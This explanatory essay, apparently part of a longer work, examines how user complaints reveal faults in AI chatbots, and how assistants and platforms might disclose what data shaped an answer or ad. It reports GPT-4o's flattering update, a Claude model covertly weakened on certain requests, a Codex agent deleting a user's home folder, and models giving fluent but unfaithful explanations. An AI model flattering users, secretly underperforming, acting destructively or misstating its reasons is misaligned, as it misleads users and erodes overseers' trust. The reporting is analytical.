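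Sometimes the outdated theory comes from the chatbot itself. In the chats that Ammari and colleagues collected, the latest from January 2024, ChatGPT told a student that it had no information on events after September 2021. Anyone who took this as a permanent fact about chatbots would be wrong about the many products that now search the web. Students also tended to use ChatGPT less in the week after it told them about such limits. If the limits put them off, they were less likely to notice when those limits went away. The student who gave up asking for research papers may have been right to do so at the time, but won't find out if the answers improve without asking again.

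## User reports as evidence of faults in AI systems

Someone who uses a chatbot every day for the same work may notice a change in it before the company that runs it does. Their complaint is a user report, and it may reveal a fault to a developer, researcher or regulator. Many reports combine an observation with an explanation. Suppose a programmer writes, "Since Tuesday it has ignored half my instructions, because the company is saving money on computers." She saw the chatbot ignore her instructions, but she is guessing about the reason, and the chatbot may be faulty even if her guess is wrong.

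When a user reports that an AI system has been ignoring her instructions since Tuesday, even her observation depends partly on memory. She can show someone an answer that ignored her instructions, but she may not have kept the earlier answers she is comparing it with. Perhaps the system seemed better last week because her tasks were easier.

### Three bugs and a suspected motive

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, was getting worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* recounts speculation that the company was throttling Claude or had quietly changed its models. On September 9, Anthropic confirmed in *Model output quality* (2025) that two bugs had degraded some answers, and thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped find them. Anthropic later described a third bug.

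InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the three bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, on August 31, affected 16% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the answers of three models for four to nine days. A fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular chip, affected a smaller model for almost two weeks. Because the symptoms and dates differed, the complaints seemed to contradict one another, and Anthropic could not trace them to a single cause.

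The users were right that Claude had got worse. Anthropic denied the suspected motive of saving computing power, saying that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. No outsider has checked this, but bugs explain the symptoms better. Some answers contained odd characters or broken code, which an effort to save computing power would be unlikely to cause. The suspicion was still reasonable at the time, since Anthropic's head of reliability acknowledged that the company also had capacity problems that summer.

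### A deliberate change among the accidents

Users made similar complaints in spring 2026, mostly about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes widespread speculation that the company was short of computing power. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, appears to have written an analysis in which she argued that Claude had gone from reading several files before changing anything to editing almost at once. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread some of the data because Anthropic had stopped showing users the model's full reasoning.

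Later in April, the company traced the complaints to three changes in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

| What changed | Dates (2026) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default effort, which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
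| Anthropic told the model to keep its messages short | April 16 to April 20 | Claude wrote worse code |

Only the bug was entirely accidental. Anthropic did not expect the instruction about length to do harm, since weeks of testing had shown none. But it lowered the default effort knowing from its own tests that the answers would be slightly less intelligent. It explained the change in a message inside the program, and most users kept the new default. Anthropic wrote in the same post that it never intentionally degrades its models, which is true only if the default setting doesn't count as part of the model. A user who gets a worse answer has little reason to care about that distinction.

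Anthropic said it shortened Claude's reasoning because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Shorter reasoning also uses less computing power, so users couldn't tell from the change alone whether the company wanted to reduce their wait or its own computing load.

Laurenzo's analysis doesn't quite fit Anthropic's account either, because the shift she measured began in late February, before any of the three changes. She may have misread some of the data, as Cherny thought, or something else may have contributed. In early February, for example, the model had begun setting its own amount of reasoning for each task.

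Another claim from the same month was much weaker. The makers of the BridgeBench test announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", gamers' slang for deliberately weakened. According to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized*, the model's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% on six tasks to 68.3% on 30. A model that still scored 83.3% on the original six would score 68.3% overall if it averaged about 65% on the other 24. The results barely changed on the tasks common to both runs, as Okoth (2026) also reports in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*. People who believed the post were right that something had gone wrong with Claude Code that month, but the post was not evidence of it.

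### Counting complaints

Suppose a million people use a chatbot each day and normally send 1,000 complaints. If a fault affects 10,000 users and 5% of them complain about it, the company receives 1,500 complaints that day. If people complain independently of one another, the normal total will typically vary by only about 32 a day, which is the square root of 1,000, so an extra 500 is very unlikely to be chance. Even if weekends and news stories made the total vary by 100, the company should notice the jump.

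Only one in three of the 1,500 complaints is about the fault. The others are about bad luck, misunderstandings and older problems. An engineer could read ten complaints, find good reasons to dismiss most of them, and wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. Each complaint is still informative, because a user who complains has a 33% chance of being affected, compared with 1% for a randomly chosen user.

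A smaller fault might not show up in the total. If it affected 500 people, the company would get 25 extra complaints, which is less than the normal variation. The company could still find the fault if the symptom were unusual. Suppose only two people a day normally complain that the chatbot switched languages in the middle of a sentence. If 27 people report this today, nearly all of them have probably encountered the same fault.

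In late 2025, developers of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, traced reports of language switching to a bug that had affected less than 0.25% of sessions, according to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). In July 2026, "a handful of reports" that Codex had deleted people's files prompted an investigation. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that this mostly happened when users had given the model full access to their computer without safeguards. The model tried to redefine the user's home folder as a temporary one, made a mistake, and deleted the real one. Such a report is stronger evidence of a fault than the common complaint that "it got dumber", because few people report a deleted home folder unless they have lost one.

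### When complaints spread

The calculation assumes that people decide to complain independently. But a popular post saying that the chatbot has got worse could persuade one more user in every 2,000 to complain. That would also produce 500 extra complaints, even without a fault. These complaints may be honest, because a chatbot gives some bad answers every day, and someone who has just read the post is more likely to notice one and blame the company.

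Independent reports of a fault quickly add up to strong evidence. If each report is twice as probable when there is a fault as when there isn't, ten independent reports have a combined likelihood ratio of 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024. If nine of the ten people are only repeating what they read in the first report, the ratio is still 2. Most real sets of complaints will fall somewhere in between, because people who repeat a rumour often have some experience of their own.

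Rumours can also help uncover a real fault. A user who blamed her own prompt may report the problem only after reading that others had it too. A company that ignores every complaint made after a popular post will therefore discard accurate reports along with mistaken ones.

Investigators can help separate complaints caused by real faults from those caused by rumour by looking for patterns that users couldn't have known about. Suppose a tenth of requests go to an older type of server, and users can't tell which type answered them. If a rumour alone caused the complaints, about a tenth of them should concern requests handled by the older servers. If the share is 40%, those servers are probably at fault.

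In October 2025, after several weeks of complaints, Codex's developers changed the feedback command so that they could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. They also tested each type of hardware, found slight problems with some of the older machines, and removed those machines.

Investigators found no large fault in Codex that would explain a steady decline. They found several small problems, and they also found that more users had connected Codex to many other tools, which tends to make it perform worse. Some users had complained that tasks were taking longer, although the company's measurements showed its systems responding faster than before. In a few of the reported sessions, tasks did take longer, but this was because the model was retrying them and waiting longer each time, not because of slow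 servers, the obvious explanation.

Codex's developers also missed a fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by a user named Fitch, describes how a security feature released on October 1 deleted certain settings before Codex ran other programs. Without those settings, some programs could no longer find the fast mathematical software installed on the user's computer and silently switched to a slower version. Diagnostic tools could not detect the deletion because it happened before they started. OpenAI fixed the fault in January 2026, the day after Fitch reported it, and credited him in the release notes. A user who read the October findings and still insisted that Codex was slow could easily have been right.

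### A fault that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, even delusional or destructive ones. OpenAI had recognized that something was wrong by April 27 and began withdrawing the update on April 28.

Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). But the automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

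People may enjoy a flattering answer and give it a thumbs-up, so favourable ratings can hide flattery. The ratings may also have helped cause it, because OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals it used to train the update. Written complaints were more useful because people could say what was wrong. Someone who saw ChatGPT praise a friend's terrible business plan could recognise flattery that the friend had missed.

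OpenAI concluded in hindsight that it should have paid more attention to the testers, but it didn't report in its review how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Suppose they feel uneasy about 80% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones, and that one update in ten is faulty. Their unease then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to about 31%. This might not justify cancelling an update, but it would justify spending a few days finding out what felt wrong. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process at the time, and said it would add one.

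### Answers from another model

Companies can also change which model answers a user. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, came with a router, software that selects a model for each request. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI soon had to fix faulty routing.

The next month, ChatGPT users complained that OpenAI was secretly replacing the model they had chosen. A paying customer wrote in a post on OpenAI's forum, *There's been no official announcement, no consent*, that they kept selecting GPT-4o but saw "GPT-5" listed under most answers. The customer concluded that OpenAI was phasing out GPT-4o without admitting it.

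On September 28, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models for a single message when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. In the same statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), he said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. OpenAI had announced such switching earlier that month, but The Decoder notes that the announcement concerned "acute distress", a much narrower category. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that users could not turn the switching off.

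Users were right about the switching, and had reason to object that OpenAI hadn't made it clear. The label under an answer was good evidence of which model had written it but weak evidence of why, because the same label would appear whether OpenAI was quietly retiring GPT-4o or trying to protect people in distress. The customer might have learned more by sending 20 questions about cooking and 20 about grief. Switching mainly on the grief questions would support Turley's explanation, while switching equally often on both would count against it.

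Some hidden practices would be almost impossible to find through user reports. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that secretly weakened its answers to requests about advanced AI development. The company estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). With a million daily users, that would be about 300 people. If 5% of them complained, there would be at most 15 extra complaints a day. The share would probably be lower, because a deliberately weakened answer looks like an ordinary weak one.

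People learned of the safeguard from a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety, where Anthropic had disclosed it. After several prominent researchers objected, the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. The company really had held its model back secretly, but its stated aim was to avoid helping others with risky research, not to save money.

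### Everyday auditing

Before chatbots became common, researchers had already studied how users find faults in algorithmic systems. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) describe how people detect, understand and question harmful behaviour in systems they use every day. They argue that users can find problems that formal audits miss, even without knowing how the algorithm works. Millions of users try things that a small team of auditors, which has to decide in advance what to test, would not think of.

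In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic cropping of pictures seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. They posted long images with one face at each end to see which the preview would show. Twitter had tested the software for racial bias before releasing it and found none. When it tested again, it found a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people, and it later dropped automatic cropping for most pictures. The users were right about the direction of the bias, but it was smaller than their most striking examples suggested. People tend to post the pictures that make the point and leave out those where the preview showed the Black face.

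In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) used interviews, diaries and workshops to study how people search for harmful behavior in algorithms. What people looked for depended heavily on their own experience of bias, and they made better sense of what they found when they worked together. These findings are a good reason to involve many kinds of people. They also mean that the number of complaints about a problem depends on who is looking as well as on how common the problem is.

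*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool built to make the search for faults more systematic. Each participant rated a small set of online comments, and the tool predicted how that person would rate many more. It then showed where these predictions differed from the scores of a program that detects toxic comments. The 17 participants, none of them technical experts, found problems that formal audits had already identified and some that had received little attention, such as the program's failure to flag veiled hate. Auditors can use these differences to decide what to examine, though a difference is not necessarily a fault, since people disagree about which comments are toxic.

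### Who gets believed

Users who have found a real problem still have to convince others that it exists. *"Shadowbanning is not a thing"* (Cotter, 2021) examines this difficulty among Instagram influencers who suspected that the platform was secretly limiting who saw their posts. Platforms know far more about their algorithms than users do, so people tend to defer to them. Cotter argues that a platform can exploit this to make users doubt what they have correctly observed and to make their criticism look ignorant, which she calls "black box gaslighting".

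The title of Cotter's paper, "Shadowbanning is not a thing," quotes Instagram's head. The company later added that people use "shadowbanning" to describe many different experiences, and that most of a person's followers won't see any given post even when nothing is wrong. This is a fair point, because drops in attention are common in a ranked feed. But Instagram also openly kept some posts it considered inappropriate out of its recommendations. It could therefore deny shadowbanning under a narrow definition even when an influencer was right to think that the platform had stopped their posts from reaching new people.

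Cotter interviewed 17 influencers and studied what people wrote about the dispute online. This is enough to show how a platform's authority can silence users, but not how often the influencers' suspicions were correct.

Some Claude Code users also said that Anthropic had "gaslit" them before it confirmed the faults in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The company's account suggests a more innocent explanation for at least part of the delay. Its tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments made the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning harder to reproduce. A company can sincerely deny a real fault because its tests missed it. It therefore matters to users what the company checked, since a test that is likely to miss a fault is weak evidence that the user is wrong.

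A company that says "We never reduce quality to save money" is denying a motive, and the statement could be true even on a day when the answers are terrible. Anthropic's notice in September 2025 was better than a bare denial because it confirmed the decline and gave dates for the bugs before rejecting the motive. OpenAI was less informative when users complained about GPT-5.5 in May 2026. AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* says that the company announced within a day that it had fixed two issues, but did not say what they were. Users learned that they had probably been right about the decline, but still could not test their theories about its cause.

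### Reports that someone can check

A user usually can't see the system prompt, the server that handled a request, what the product has removed from the conversation, or whether the company is testing a different version on them. Sometimes it is even hard to tell which model answered. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, when Claude Code passed certain requests from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model, it recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer. People testing Fable had to search the logs to avoid crediting or blaming it for the other model's work.

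Users also can't easily measure a modest decline. Suppose a chatbot used to complete 80% of someone's tasks correctly and now completes 70%. The user would need to check roughly 300 tasks from before the change and 300 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline. Most people remember only a few failures and have a vague impression of how well the chatbot used to work.

Users can save the full prompt and answer, and note the version and time. An engineer can then compare the time with a list of recent changes. A user who reported that Claude kept forgetting its reasons, but only in sessions left open over lunch, would have come close to diagnosing the bug of March 26 without knowing anything about the code.

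Fitch's report about Codex included a short command that anyone could run twice, once in an ordinary terminal and once inside Codex, to see that a setting had disappeared. He also found that a calculation took about 2.7 seconds with the fault and 0.24 seconds without it. Few users could have done this, but many could keep ten prompts whose answers they have checked and run each several times when the chatbot seems worse.

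Comparing results with other people also helps, as long as it doesn't start a rumour. If the programmer asks a colleague, "Has it been ignoring your instructions too?", the colleague will probably remember a time when it did. She would learn more by giving him the prompt without saying what went wrong. If his account gives good answers and hers doesn't, the cause may be something in her account, such as a stored memory or a setting.

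Users can also acknowledge what they don't know when they report a fault. In *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, a forum post from September 2026, a user wrote that tasks that used to take a while now finished almost instantly, with much poorer results. They mentioned other people's claims that OpenAI was sending requests to a weaker model, but said they couldn't verify this for their own account. An engineer who knew no such switching was happening would still have a reason to investigate the change in speed and quality.

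Finally, the report has to reach someone who can check it. A feedback button is often the best route because it can attach details the user can't see, though the user may have to share a private conversation. Companies can make reports easier to check by having their employees use the same version as the public. OpenAI did this during the Codex investigation, and Anthropic promised after its own investigation that more of its staff would do so. But an engineer who can find a bug may not know why managers chose a setting, or may not be free to say. If users suspect the company's motives, they need someone independent to investigate, such as a researcher who can run controlled tests or a regulator who can demand internal records.

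## How assistants can disclose what they know and why

Users would have less to guess about if products showed them what they knew and how they had found it out. But a disclosure will correct a folk theory only if it answers the reasons people had for holding it. The woman with the tent ad was surprised on a particular evening, could think of no other way for a company to know about the tent, and would not have believed a denial. To change her mind, a disclosure would have to:

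1. appear when and where the surprise occurs, because she probably won't go looking for it;
2. name the data the system used, such as a visit to a camping website on May 3;
3. rule out the source she suspects, if the system really didn't use it;
4. give her, or someone she trusts, a way to check it.

Suppose a user is shown a tent after talking about camping, and she suspects that her assistant was listening. If the assistant says "We never listen to your conversations," she can't check the claim and still doesn't know why she saw the tent. "You visited a camping website" would explain the tent, but the company could have that record and also be listening.

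### Lights and logs for the microphone

Since 2020, iPhones have shown an orange dot at the top of the screen while an app uses the microphone. Android phones have had a green indicator since 2021. But the woman had no reason to watch her phone as it lay on the table at lunch, and she became suspicious hours later, after any indicator would have disappeared.

A record of microphone use would help her more. The iPhone's App Privacy Report, once its owner has switched it on, lists the apps that used the microphone in the past seven days, and Android's privacy dashboard has a similar list. Suppose she thinks there is a 7% chance that an app was listening and a 3% chance that the phone's maker was. Suppose also that the record would show an app's listening 95% of the time, but would never show the maker's. If the record shows no app using the microphone during lunch, the chance that an app was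 listening drops to about 0.4%, and the chance that either was listening drops from 10% to about 3.6%.

What remains is almost entirely her suspicion of the phone's maker, which also wrote the software that keeps the record. She can't check that software herself, but researchers can compare a device's indicator with what the device sends. When they did this with smart speakers, they found that all but one turned on its light whenever it sent sound. An indicator deserves more trust once outsiders have tested it this way.

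The microphone dot also shows only part of what the phone is doing. It doesn't come on for the small program that waits for "Hey Siri", because it would then be on all the time. It also doesn't show what an app does with the sound, so a voice message and a secret recording look the same.

### "Why am I seeing this ad?"

Facebook puts its explanations in the right place, in a menu attached to each ad. To find out whether they were complete and correct, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, collected about 26,000 ads and their explanations from 35 users over five months. This data didn't show what targeting the advertisers had requested, so the researchers also ran 96 experiments in which they bought ads and compared each ad's explanation with the targeting they had requested.

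When the researchers targeted people interested in both instant messaging and mobile phones, Facebook's explanation named only one of the two. Facebook seemed to prefer demographic attributes to interests, and interests to behaviours, and then to pick the attribute that the most people shared, which tends to be the least informative. If an advertiser targeted people interested in both music and debt relief, the explanation would probably mention music. A dishonest advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive criterion by adding a popular one. When the researchers used data from a broker, the explanation named the broker but not whether the data concerned income or home ownership.

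Some explanations also mentioned factors that had played no part. The researchers set no location for certain ads, yet the explanations always gave location as a possible reason. Andreou and colleagues call this misleading rather than incorrect, because the explanations said only that location "may" be a reason. A user who believes such an explanation could still turn off location sharing and expect the ads to stop.

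Facebook replied that it tries to catch advertisers who hide their criteria when it reviews ads before they run, according to Quartz's *Why am I seeing this ad explanations on Facebook are incomplete*. That may deter some dishonest advertisers, but it doesn't help users who see ads from honest ones. A better defence of incomplete explanations is that a full list could be unreadable, and Andreou and colleagues accept that a short explanation can be preferable to a complete one. Quartz also describes people who wanted specific explanations but found it creepy to be told about their exact purchases, and preferred to hear that they were loyal to a brand. A company could meet both wishes by showing one short line and letting users tap for the details.

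By 2024, Facebook's ad explanations had a different problem. Advertisers can now let Meta's software find their audience, which may leave few criteria for an explanation to list. For *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) collected 3,868 ads from 201 users. Many were for things available only in one area, such as an event or clinic. For 67% of these local ads, the explanation contained only generic information, such as that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States. The researchers suspect that automated targeting is the reason, but they could not see how each advertiser had chosen its audience.

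Suppose the woman opens the explanation for her tent ad and reads that the shop wanted to reach people aged 18 and older. She would read the same sentence whether the ad came from a website visit, her friend's search or a recording of her lunch, so it gives her no reason to change her mind. It may even make her more suspicious, because she knows her age can't be the whole reason.

### Buttons that reassure

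Castleman and Korolova also tested whether people can change the ads they see. They asked a randomly chosen half of their participants to mark "See less" for one topic, either parenting or weight control. Facebook's help page had promised that people who did this "won't get as many ads about that topic". The researchers then measured the average share of ads on the topic, counting a loosely related ad as half:

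| Topic and group | Before | After one to two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, no change to settings | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Parenting, marked "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Weight control, no change to settings | 2.9% | 16.1% |
| Weight control, marked "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |

Ads about weight control increased in both groups, probably in part because the researchers had asked participants who saw none to visit the websites of companies such as WeightWatchers. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective. That is a little too strong, because the study could easily have missed a modest effect. For both topics, the people who marked "See less" did better than the others, but there were only 74 of them and each shared at most 22 ads. The study does show that the button doesn't reliably stop such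 ads.

A control may please people even if it does nothing. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues built an experimental feed with settings that sometimes worked and sometimes didn't. Viewers were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. They often blamed themselves when the feed did not behave as they expected. A company that installed fake settings might therefore receive fewer complaints and mistake this for success.

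Later results suggest that companies could not count on this. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, found a much smaller placebo effect than the original study did. Vaccaro worked on both studies, so the later one is hard to dismiss as a rival's work. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people on whether choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets, makes people feel more likely to get what they want. It rarely did. But feeling likely to win a lottery is different from being satisfied with a feed, so these experiments are only loosely relevant to fake settings.

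Even a weak placebo can do harm, because someone who thinks an ineffective setting has solved the problem has no reason to look for one that works. The woman who would switch off her microphone, for example, would still see ads based on her browsing history.

How often people use a button is also poor evidence that it works. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a live test of feedback buttons tailored to the post on the screen. The buttons increased clicks by 3.3%, but the feed did not improve significantly unless the system also re-ranked posts in response. Conversely, some users thought TikTok's "Not Interested" button did nothing, although Kaplan and colleagues found that it usually reduced unwanted videos.

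A company could help with both problems by showing people what a control has done. A week after someone rejects cooking videos, for example, the app could report that they made up 5% of the feed that week, down from 30% the week before. Users could then tell if the button did nothing, though a drop wouldn't prove that the button caused it, because tastes and seasons change too.

Most people will never see a disclosure that sits in a settings menu. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), most platforms said that no more than a few percent of their users used controls over ranking. Some platforms had tried to increase use by attaching the control to each post, where users would see it when something looked wrong.

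### What assistants show now

An assistant can surprise people when it recalls something from an old conversation, knows where they are, answers with a different model or shows an ad. Companies have mostly handled these surprises separately.

ChatGPT keeps a list of saved memories that users can read and delete. In April 2025, OpenAI also let it draw on past chats, but the details it picked up from them did not appear in that list. A list also shows only what the assistant could use, so a user who wants to know why an answer mentioned a brand of lamp would have to find the lamp in the list and then guess whether that memory affected the answer.

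The labels that revealed OpenAI's model switching in September 2025 appeared at the right moment but did not include a reason for it. An expert could check Claude Code's separate log of some switches, but an ordinary user would not see it.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. It said it would label the ads, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT says. Labels address the worry that people will mistake an ad for advice, but the man who suspected his chatbot of selling him a lamp was worried about the answer itself. OpenAI's promise not to let ads influence answers covers his worry, but he can't verify it alone. An independent auditor could check it by asking the same questions many times on accounts with and without ads and comparing the recommendations.

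The tent ad is harder to explain with Meta's assistant because on December 16, 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with it, typed or spoken, to choose the posts and ads they see in its apps. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to show ads. The change did not at first apply in the European Union or Britain.

If the woman had asked Meta's assistant about tents on her phone at lunch, a tent ad on Instagram that evening could result from Meta's announced policy. Meta could no longer truthfully tell her that nothing she says to her phone affects her ads, though it could still deny recording what she says to her friend. Someone who already suspects the company may not distinguish between using what she asks the assistant and recording her conversations, so Meta has to be specific. "You asked Meta AI about tents at 1:10 p.m." would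 explain the ad and show her exactly which words the company had used.

### The assistant that knew the city

A man asks an assistant how late he can plant garlic. It replies that in Leeds he has until about the end of November. He lives in Leeds, but he can't remember telling it that.

The city could have got into the answer in several ordinary ways. The app may have estimated it from his internet address, which usually gives a rough location. He may have let the app use his phone's precise location, or mentioned Leeds in a chat last March. The assistant may have run a web search that returned pages about gardening in Yorkshire. The model could also have guessed from something he wrote, such as a complaint about the Headingley traffic.

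A user asks how the assistant knew his city. The assistant might reply, "I don't have access to your location." This may be true in the narrow sense that it can't read his phone's location sensor, but he has just seen it name his city. He will probably conclude that it is lying and take a harmless estimate as evidence that it is hiding something.

The model could instead generate an explanation, for example that it chose Leeds as an example of a city with cold winters. If the app had put his city in the model's instructions, the model might correctly give that as the reason. But it could produce a wrong explanation just as fluently, and he has no way to tell whether the one he got is right.

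The software that prepares the model's input is better placed than the model to report what information the model received, because it handles each item first. It could keep a record and show a line under the answer: "City: Leeds, estimated from your internet address. Saved memories: not used. Precise location: permission off."

| | Appears at the surprise | Names the data | Rules out other sources | User can check it |
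|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague denial | If he asks | No | Too vaguely to help | No |
| Generated explanation | If he asks | Yes, but perhaps wrongly | Perhaps wrongly | Only by finding other evidence |
| Logged record | Yes, if the app shows it with the answer | Yes | Yes, for sources the record covers | Partly |

He can test the record without relying on the company's word. He could use a VPN, which makes internet traffic appear to come from somewhere else, to connect through Bristol, then open a new chat and ask about garlic again. Suppose the assistant would name Bristol 80% of the time if it relied on his internet address, and 1% of the time if it didn't. An answer naming Bristol would then favour the record by a likelihood ratio of 80. An answer naming Leeds would suggest that the assistant had another source.

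A record of what went into the model still doesn't prove what the model used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes methods that delete or replace part of a model's input and measure how much its output changes. The company could run the garlic question 20 times with the line about Leeds and 20 times without it. If the model names Leeds 19 times with the line and never without it, the line is causing the model to name Leeds. This would cost too much to do for every answer, but a company could do it when a user disputes a record, or let an auditor test a sample of answers.

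The model should also have access to the record, because people may ask the chatbot instead of clicking a label, as most did in Tang and colleagues' experiment. If the man asks the assistant how it knew his city, it should look up and quote the record instead of composing a reason. He can then check the quote against the line on the screen.

Telling users what each answer drew on has drawbacks. A company that keeps detailed records of this creates more personal data, which it must protect and eventually delete. On a shared tablet, a notice that says "Saved memory: looking for a divorce lawyer" could do more harm than leaving the user unsure where an answer came from. People will also soon stop reading a notice that appears under every answer. An app could show it only when an answer contains a personal detail that the user hasn't mentioned in the current conversation. If that were true of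 two of the 50 answers a person gets in a day, the person would see the notice only twice and would be more likely to read it.

### Whether disclosure improves judgement

Some evidence suggests that people trust a system more when they can see how it works. For *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 users of Mastodon, a social network that no single company runs, and had them try a prototype for curating their own feeds. They found that a design with seams, meaning one that lets users see some of how it works, can increase trust in algorithmic curation. People often move to Mastodon because they want more control over their feeds, so they may appreciate seams more than most people do.

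More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Sun distinguishes between an explanation's plausibility (whether it seems coherent to people), its utility (whether it helps them do what they want to do), and its faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model actually reached its answer). The explanation that Leeds was an example of a cold city is plausible and might satisfy the man completely, but it is unfaithful if the city really came from his internet address. Sun warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence and hide a model's failures.

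Faithful disclosures can also disappoint, as FeedVis did by showing Facebook users what was missing from their feeds but not why.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources helped people reject wrong answers, while explanations did not. A record of the man's city is more like a source than an explanation, because it names an item he can change or delete. There is therefore reason to expect such records to improve people's judgement, though the evidence comes from experiments on factual questions. Researchers could test this properly by planting errors in some of the records and checking whether users noticed. If users trusted false records as much as true ones, the records would be making them feel better informed without improving their judgement.

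### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 50*, companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction.

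Article 50 also requires companies to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated audio, images, video and text. Organisations that use AI systems must label deepfakes and some published text on matters of public interest, and must tell people when they use emotion recognition or sort people by biometric data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave companies until December 2, 2026, to add the machine-readable marks if their systems were already on the market, but it did not delay the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

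The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the duty. A company can't meet it with a sentence in its terms and conditions or by calling the product an "assistant". The US regulator similarly thought that clicking through an app's terms was not adequate consent to the use of voice data. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice, financial advice and AI companions. It also wants companies to avoid showing notices so often that people stop noticing them.

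The notice only has to tell people that they are dealing with something artificial. Article 50 does not require the assistant to tell the man in Leeds how it got his city, which saved memories it used, or whether a different model answered. The Commission wants AI agents, which act on someone's behalf, to disclose who they are acting for. A hotel clerk would learn which guest an agent was booking for, but the rule doesn't require the agent to tell the guest that a hotel chain paid for the recommendation.

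The Commission also says that the notice will help people calibrate their trust in what an AI system tells them. The notice may make people more careful in general, but it can't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, because it accompanies both.

The duty to announce an AI system also doesn't cover the software that chose the tent ad, because the guidelines exclude recommender systems that don't converse with people. Other European laws cover some of the gaps. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main factors in their rankings, and consumer law forbids companies from misleading people about a product's main characteristics. People can also ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. The company normally has a month to reply, so the woman would get her answer long after the ad had gone, and a copy of her data wouldn't by itself show which item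 led to the ad.
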